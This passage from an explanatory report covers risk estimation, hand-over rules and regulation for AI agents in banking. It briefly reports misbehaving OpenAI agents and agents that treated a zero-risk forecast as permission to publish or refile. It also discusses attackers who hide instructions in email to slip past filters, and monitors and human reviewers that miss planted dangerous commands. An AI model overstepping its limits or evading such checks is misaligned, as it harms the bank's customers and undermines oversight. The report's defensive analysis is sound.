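Entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, measures how undecided the agent is. Drift measures how far its beliefs have moved since the previous day. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 5% of the last 60 trading days. With an entropy of 0.8, a drift of 0.5 and a shortfall of 3%, the score is 0.8 × 1.5 × 3% = 3.6%.

Dixon tested the method on US share prices from 2021 to 2025. The score averaged 0.6% and peaked at 3.4% during the market turmoil of spring 2025. A bank could use it to detect when an agent is undecided while losses are high. However, an agent that is completely certain has an entropy of zero and so scores zero even if it is wrong, although Dixon acknowledges that a confident, mistaken agent can be dangerous. The shortfall is also a rough estimate, since 5% of 60 days is only three days.

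### Attackers who adapt

The methods described so far mostly assume that the future will resemble the past or what experts expect. Attackers can deliberately break this assumption. Suppose the bank's filter blocks 99 of 100 known ways to hide an instruction in an email. If attackers picked one at random each time, 1% of attacks would get through. But an attacker who tries all 100 will find the one that works and keep using it. Touzet and colleagues note that risk models built on past cyberattacks quickly become obsolete for this reason.

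Nagaraj and Lee argue that the bank should therefore plan for the worst case over a set of possible attackers, not for an average attack. To keep the worst case realistic, they subtract what the attack would cost the attacker:

worst case = the highest value of (expected harm − cost to the attacker)

An attack that does $100,000 of harm and costs the attacker $90,000 scores $10,000. One that does $60,000 of harm and costs $10,000 scores $50,000, so it is the one to plan for. This scoring treats harm to the bank as the attacker's goal, which is more realistic for a saboteur than for a thief.

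In the simulation, 53% of the combinations of safeguards tested were acceptable against the expected attacker, but only 38% were acceptable against an attacker 1.5 times as strong. For one acceptable combination, a moderate increase in every aspect of the attack at once raised harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times the bank's limits.

The result depends on which attackers the bank includes. If it includes one who can defeat every safeguard, no agent will be acceptable. If it leaves out a method that real criminals use, the "worst case" will be too optimistic. The bank doesn't have to assign each attack a probability, but it still has to judge which attacks are possible.

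### What incident records can show

Real failures are the most direct evidence, but published records rarely give a rate. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, but the number of runs that produced them is unknown. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if there were a million runs, and one in 53 million if there were a billion. Chance variation in the count adds much less uncertainty, since 19 observed cases are consistent with an underlying average of about 11 to 30.

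The number of unreported cases is also unknown. If OpenAI noticed and published one case in ten, there were 190 in total. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried about such selection effects. They added that incident reports often leave out which tools or abilities an AI system used, and that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did.

A count of reported failures can still show that a kind of failure happens, and if the reports are accurate, it is a minimum for the true number. But a rise from 19 to 40 cases wouldn't show that agents had become less safe, because people might be using them more or OpenAI might be disclosing more.

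The same problem affects estimates of how well a safeguard works. In Dixon's example, an approval process reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, an apparent improvement of 80%. If the agent handled half as many tasks in the second year, the number of unauthorised actions per task fell by only 60%. A bank can avoid this mistake with its own agents by recording every run, including the uneventful ones.

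### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics object that these methods make guesses look like measurements. Several workshop participants warned that a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when its results depend heavily on poorly supported inputs. Either of the bank's estimates, six or 15 events a year, would look authoritative in a report that didn't mention the assumption behind it.

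One reply is that people make these judgements anyway, and stating them as numbers makes them easier to criticise. Two experts who agree that an attack is "unlikely" may have probabilities of 1% and 20% in mind. Murray and colleagues publish their figures so that experts can find where they disagree, but advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands and written reasons for a similar purpose.

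This reply is convincing when a bank is deciding what to study or which safeguard to improve. The range of 0.1 to 50 events is very wide, but it was enough to show that the attempt rate deserves more attention than the miss rate. The reply is much weaker when a bank wants to show that an agent is safe enough to use, because the same range can't show that there will be less than one event a year. Jackson and colleagues add that a model covers only the scenarios somebody chose to include, so its total may be an underestimate.

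Better validation would help, but nobody can confirm a forecast of catastrophes without waiting for the events it is meant to prevent. Workshop participants suggested varying each input to see whether the conclusion changes, and updating a risk model when its assumptions fail as well as on fixed dates. They also suggested testing parts of a risk model by experiment. For example, researchers can measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers and compare the result with what the experts predicted. The bank could do the same with its checker by asking its experts to predict how many of the 200 planted actions will get through, then counting how many do.

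## When should a running system stop, ask or hand over to a person?

A failure rate measured before launch is an average over many tasks. Even if the bank knows that its agent gets 2% of tasks wrong, it still has to decide what to do about the current one. Much of the evidence for that decision, such as a vague request, conflicting records or a tool error, appears only during the run. Conditions may also have changed since the tests. The bank therefore has to keep estimating risk while the agent runs, and it needs a rule for turning each estimate into a decision.

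### The rejection rule

The standard rule goes back to Chow's work in 1970 on classifiers that can decline to answer. Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, an error costs L, and a review by an employee costs c. If the agent goes ahead, the expected cost is pL. If it hands over to an employee who always gets it right, the cost is c. The agent should therefore hand over when

pL > c, or p > c/L

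Suppose a review costs $5. If a mistake with a fee costs $200, the agent should ask for review when the chance of error is above 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%, so it can go ahead if it is at least 97.5% sure. For an irreversible $50,000 transfer, the threshold is 5 ÷ 50,000, or 0.01%, so the agent would have to be at least 99.99% sure.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated. The bank can check this at the first threshold, because 1,000 actions with a stated error risk of 2.5% should produce about 25 errors. To confirm calibration at the second, it would need about 30,000 transfers without an error, by the rule of three. A small miscalibration would also be expensive. If the agent reports 99.99% confidence but is right 99.9% of the time, skipping a $5 review costs the bank $50 per transfer on average. The confidence measures that Oh and colleagues tested often predicted failure little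 better than chance, so they aren't reliable enough for such a strict threshold.

Actions with severe consequences therefore need limits that apply however confident the agent is. For example, the payment software could refuse every large transfer until an employee approves it. Lin and colleagues describe this approach as capability gating, which grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible operations before the agent starts. It is crude because employees will review many correct transfers. But reviewing 10,000 transfers costs $50,000, so the reviews pay for themselves if they stop one bad transfer.

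Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar limit for the company's coding agent. An automated check reviews the agent's actions and is designed never to approve some of them, such as sending secrets to an outside server. This works only if the check recognises such an action, so a limit built into the payment software would be stronger.

A low risk estimate shouldn't count as permission to act. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish something. In another case, an agent repeated a filing after similar advice. These individual cases don't show how often this happens.

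Reviewers also make mistakes. If an employee has a probability e of getting the case wrong, the agent should hand over when (p − e)L > c. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of making an error (p), the error would cost $200 (L), and a review costs $5 (c). Handing over to an employee with a 4% error rate reduces the expected loss by $12, which justifies the review, but an employee with an 8% error rate reduces it by only $4. The cases the agent is most likely to get wrong are therefore not always the best ones to hand over, because the employee may be just as likely to get them wrong.

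### Matching the response to the source

The best response depends on which of the five sources of agent uncertainty is involved, and handing over to a person is only one option. If the agent doesn't know which card the customer means, it should ask, because only the customer can say and no bank document contains the answer. If it is unsure of the rule on waiving fees, it should look the rule up, because the customer probably doesn't know it either. If it doubts a balance, it should repeat the query. If it misread something early on, it should go back and undo the steps that followed.

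A single uncertainty score can't show which of these responses is right. Kirchhof and colleagues add that if the system is still uncertain after a search, it can explain why, what the options are and what information would help.

An agent also has to choose which question to ask. In one method that Lin and colleagues review, the agent picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's intention the most, and asks it only if the reduction is worth the interruption. In the bank's case, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong card and each error costs $200, so asking about the card is worth $100. The agent may be even less certain why the customer paid late, but asking about that is worth nothing if the reason doesn't affect what the agent should do.

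### Intervention advantage

A high risk of failure doesn't show that stepping in would help. Suppose two of the agent's tasks each have an 80% chance of failing. In the first, the agent is about to change the wrong card, and an employee who took over would succeed 90% of the time. In the second, it has already sent money to a stranger, and an employee would succeed only 20% of the time. The intervention advantage is

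expected value if the bank steps in − expected value if the agent continues

If success is worth $100 and the employee's time costs $5, the advantage of handing over is (90 − 5) − 20 = $65 in the first task and (20 − 5) − 20 = −$5 in the second. A rule based only on the risk of failure would treat the two tasks alike.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agent runs in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, up to a chosen point. From there, they tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the risk score can't separate the two kinds of case, because it changes the scores without changing their order. In one test, recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the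 decisions.

They then trained a controller on the results of the different actions and tested it on 300 new tasks. Small models did the tasks, and GPT-5.4 took over when called. A rule based on predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks and completed 37%. The controller handed over 35% and completed 45%, compared with 40% completed by always handing over.

Some of this improvement may come from better decisions about when to stop. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer. The training also requires replaying a task from the middle, which a bank could do in a simulator but not on customers' accounts.

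### Interventions that cause failures

Interrupting an agent can also spoil a task that it would have completed. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that an intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive only when p > d/(r + d). If interventions rescue 30% of the bank's failures and spoil 10% of its successes, the threshold is 25%. They would then lower the success rate of an agent that fails 20% of tasks by two points, and raise that of one that fails 40% by six.

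In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict an agent's failures, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predictor expected a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning. On HotpotQA questions, undoing actions cut the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38% and that of Qwen-3-8B from 57% to 53%, and left GLM-4.7 at 70%. Undoing actions can therefore do harm even when the failure predictor is accurate.

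Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d by running about 50 tasks with and without interventions. In their ALFWorld trial, the agent failed 89% of the time, above the 82% threshold, so they expected interventions to help. On 202 tasks, the best intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. However, an agent that rarely succeeds has few successes that interventions could spoil, so a 50-task trial gives only a rough estimate of d.

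### Do models decline and ask when they should?

Language models have often been bad at deciding when to stop, though a bank might prefer to leave that decision to the agent. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also traced the problem to this training. The models it tested wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

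AI systems may fail to stop or ask partly because they don't act on uncertainty they have already detected. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but often don't say so when it isn't.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for missing information. They added 1,131 gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions, to 300 database and software tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about a real gap. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

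| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The results are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but an agent that resolves each of four gaps 61% of the time would resolve all four only 14% of the time. The four models tested now have successors. Training helped a model with 32 billion parameters ask better questions and complete more tasks.

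Every question an agent asks takes somebody's time, so it shouldn't ask about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on the harmonic mean of the share of gaps they resolve and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions scores only 14.5%. In the software tasks, 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions were relevant. If each question took $5 of an employee's time, getting one relevant question would cost about $19.

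Choosing questions more carefully can help. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that coding agents struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, but that interaction improved their performance by up to 74% when information was missing. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. With a limit of five questions, it did better for all four agents tested than methods that let the model decide whether to ask.

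### Asking in time

Clarification from a person helps less once the agent has acted on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in more than 6,000 runs. The table covers one of their three benchmarks. It shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was either the goal or the data to use.

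| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the usual steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost about three quarters of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. Very late information about the data source seems to have been worse than none, perhaps because the agent disrupted work it had nearly finished. The groups were small, so differences of a few points mean little.

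In 300 other sessions, the agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, too late for most questions about the goal. A bank could require its agent to confirm the goal before its first change to an account, and let it ask about details later.

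### How well people catch errors

Handing over helps only if the person notices what is wrong. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and approve or refuse its commands. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

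If reviewers catch a share k of errors, the rejection threshold, which is the error probability above which a review is worth its cost, becomes c/(kL), where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. For a $5 review and a $200 error, a catch rate of 13.6% raises the threshold from 2.5% to 18%, because reviewers miss most errors. With the same catch rate, reviewers would approve 86% of bad $50,000 transfers, so the bank would need a stricter limit than a request for approval.

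Adding these reviewers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 of these commands, and the reviewers caught six of those.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, though most of these are probably harmless, and reject 39% of the plans it presents. This may mean that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, but they may also reject a plan just because they prefer another. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people down, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

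Experienced users seem to approve more of an agent's actions automatically but also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. A bank can't assume that its employees will do the same. It can test them with planted errors, as it would test an automated checker, and see whether they catch a smaller share as the number of reviews rises.

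## What do regulators ask of each kind of system?

Government supervisors examine how banks manage risk, which limits a bank's choice of safeguards. In the United States, three federal agencies do much of this work: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Their guidance treats a credit model differently from a chatbot or an agent.

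### The 2011 guidance

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how correlated losses would be under stress, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* recounts. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management, which bankers usually call SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

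The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. A credit model for personal loans can therefore carry high model risk if a bank uses it for business loans, even if it works as its developers intended.

The guidance asks banks to validate a model in three ways:

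1. Validators examine its design, assumptions and data.
2. They monitor it in use, compare it with other models and track how often staff override it. Frequent overrides often mean that the model needs revision.
3. They compare its forecasts with actual outcomes, for example by backtesting.

The validators should generally have no stake in the result. They also need enough skill to find faults and enough influence to get them corrected. The guidance calls this combination "effective challenge". The bank should review every model at least once a year.

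SR 11-7 expects a bank to understand the uncertainty in a model and to show that the bank is allowing for it. It suggests reporting a range instead of a single figure, to avoid "spurious precision", and accepts that sometimes only a qualitative assessment is possible. It leaves the bank to choose the statistical tests, the width of the range and the acceptable level of error.

A bank can also allow for uncertainty by making cautious assumptions, but the FDIC text warns that these may not be as cautious as they look. Picking an extreme value from a probability distribution doesn't help if the distribution is wrong. The reserve for 120 payment errors had this weakness, because it seemed ample only on the assumption that errors were independent.

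A bank that has too little data to validate a model before using it should record that fact, tell the people who rely on the model and add other controls. A bank with a new payment agent is in much the same position. It can't easily collect 300,000 failure-free test runs, but it can cap the size of transfers.

### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as more flexible and based on principles. The table compares the two texts.

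| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | No size limit at first; the FDIC set one of $1 billion in assets in 2017 | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | Only complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
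| Use before validation | Only with other controls to compensate | Possible, for example in an urgent case, with limits on use or closer monitoring |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, including the bank's credit model. How closely the bank should check the model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much the bank relies on it to make decisions. A model that sets mortgage rates needs more scrutiny than one that chooses which customers receive a brochure.

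The new text discusses uncertainty much less. The word appears once, in a warning that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. The text still calls for banks to compare outputs with outcomes and to make sure users understand a model's limitations, but it no longer recommends ranges or explains when a cautious assumption may fail. Banks can still report ranges and check their cautious assumptions, but an examiner who sees a default forecast of 8% with no range now has less guidance to cite.

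The agencies also state that the guidance is not enforceable. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" won't lead the agencies to criticise a bank. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

### What the exclusion leaves open

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that such systems are still subject to supervision under the general expectations that apply to everything a bank does. Those expectations require the bank to control the risk, but the guidance doesn't explain how to measure the uncertainty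 of a generated letter or an agent's run.

The boundary is also unclear because the guidance doesn't define "generative" or "agentic". A language model restricted to answering "repay" or "default" performs the same task as the credit model, but an examiner could reasonably call it generative AI. If an agent uses the ordinary credit model before raising a card limit, the guidance covers the 8% forecast but not the agent's decision about how to act on it.

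The old definition in SR 11-7 didn't fit these systems well either. A letter is not a quantitative estimate, so a bank could have argued that a letter-writing model was never a "model" under that guidance. More qualitative methods outside the guidance's scope still needed rigorous controls, according to a footnote.

In April the agencies planned to ask banks and the public for information "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular.

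### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term "super intelligence" comes from Executive Order 14434, published in October, and covers the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A system therefore doesn't have to be more capable than people to qualify. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the others.

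The OCC's main principle is that stronger controls may be appropriate where a failure or misuse could have worse consequences. A bank may classify each use of AI by its possible consequences, how much power to act the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

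The same language model can therefore belong in different classes, as these hypothetical uses show.

| Use at the bank | Possible consequence | Power to act | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies for employees | A wrong promise to a customer | None | An employee reads every draft |
| Sends replies directly | A wrong promise to a customer | Sends letters | Employees check a sample afterwards |
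| Changes payment dates | A missed payment, usually reversible | Changes accounts within limits | The customer confirms each change |
| Transfers money | A loss that may be irreversible | Moves money | An employee approves large transfers |

The framework also gives an example of how to sort uses into risk tiers. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors a bank could consider when classifying a use. These include whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data are, what the system has permission to do and what other systems depend on it.

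None of the main criteria is a probability, so in Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the classification uses the damage but not the likelihood. This is sensible for a new agent, because the bank can list what the agent can do long before it can estimate how often the agent will fail. But two payment agents with the same permissions and oversight would be in the same class even if one failed 100 times as often, so the bank still needs test results to choose between them.

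According to Morrison Foerster, the section on model risk management says that certain principles of model risk management may be useful for these systems, and that a bank may adapt how much, how often and how independently it checks them. The relevant factors are the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, whether it gives different outputs for the same input, and whether a supplier updates it continuously. A credit scorecard that the bank runs itself raises few of these concerns, while a rented language model raises most of them.

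The framework suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. But it contains no prescriptive requirements, so the bank and its examiner have to decide how rare such an event must be for the bank to accept the risk, and what evidence would show that it is that rare.

The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with its examiner framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Many probably will, because it indicates what an examiner may ask. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent sends money to the wrong person, the bank should count that as an operational risk, as it would if an employee made the same mistake. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly.

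### State examiners and other supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published a guide in September 2026 with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. Many state-supervised banks are well below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance, SR 26-2, so the state guide could matter more to them.

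In February 2026, the US Treasury also published a glossary of AI terms and a risk management framework for financial services. These were the first two of six planned resources, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026).

Supervisors have still been asking banks about the excluded systems. The Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators have asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A recovery plan limits the damage from failures with many different causes, so it is useful even if nobody can estimate the probability of a failure.

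### Was the exclusion a mistake?

The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance because it leaves room for responsible innovation. The opinion article in American Banker agrees in part, noting that SR 11-7 was designed for conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was making compliance uncertain and slowing careful projects.

An annual review can be a poor fit for models that change more often. If a supplier updates its model four times a year, a bank that validates it once a year will examine only one of the four versions. Backtesting is also poorly suited to generated letters and to an agent's rare failures.

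The article criticizes the agencies for removing the old framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 led banks to name an owner and an independent validator for each model. When several agents work on one process, the output of one becomes the input of the next, and it may be unclear who is responsible for an error. American Banker expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its agents, and suggests that a bank should be able to name the person accountable for each agent.

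This objection is persuasive because much of SR 11-7 doesn't depend on the kind of model. Independent challenge, limits on use and extra controls where data are scarce would help with an agent. The instruction to consider models together if they share data or assumptions would also help, since an agent and its checker may be built on the same language model. The agencies could have kept these principles for generative and agentic AI and dropped only the requirements that don't fit.

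Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a more relaxed view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. He argues that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely. The OCC's later framework supports this view, because it builds on existing practices for managing technology, suppliers and operational risk. But it only partly answers the critics, because it is addressed to the OCC's own examiners and gives banks no standard that they can be sure of meeting.

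### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to all industries and classifies many systems by their purpose. It lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the bank's credit model must meet detailed requirements. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and manage them throughout the system's life. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, but they must suit the system's purpose.

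The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent that decides who gets a loan would be high-risk because of that task, while one that only moves payment dates probably would not be. A chatbot that answers letters mainly has to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. So in both the EU and the US, the most detailed requirements apply to the credit model, whose uncertainty is the easiest of the three to measure.

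Companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act's Code of Practice calls on its signatories to estimate and model systemic risks, meaning society-wide risks, with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. California's law SB 53 and the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul also call for assessments of systemic risk but largely leave the method open.

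One developer could therefore submit a Monte Carlo simulation and another a set of written scenarios, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for comparing them. Leaving the term undefined lets the requirement keep up with research, but it also lets developers choose a method that favours them. A bank could not learn from either assessment how often the model will misstate a fee, because the Code addresses much larger harms.

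### Voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no power to supervise banks, but many organisations use its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. In it, NIST asks organisations to choose ways to measure their most significant risks and to document any risks they can't or won't measure. For the bank's agent, one measure might be the rate of harmful transfers. A companion document from 2024 applies the framework to generative AI and lists confabulation, the confident statement of false content, as one of the main risks. Under both documents, the organisation decides how much risk to accept.

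Singapore published a voluntary framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. A bank could follow this advice without estimating how often its agent fails, but it would still have to decide which actions are important enough to need approval.
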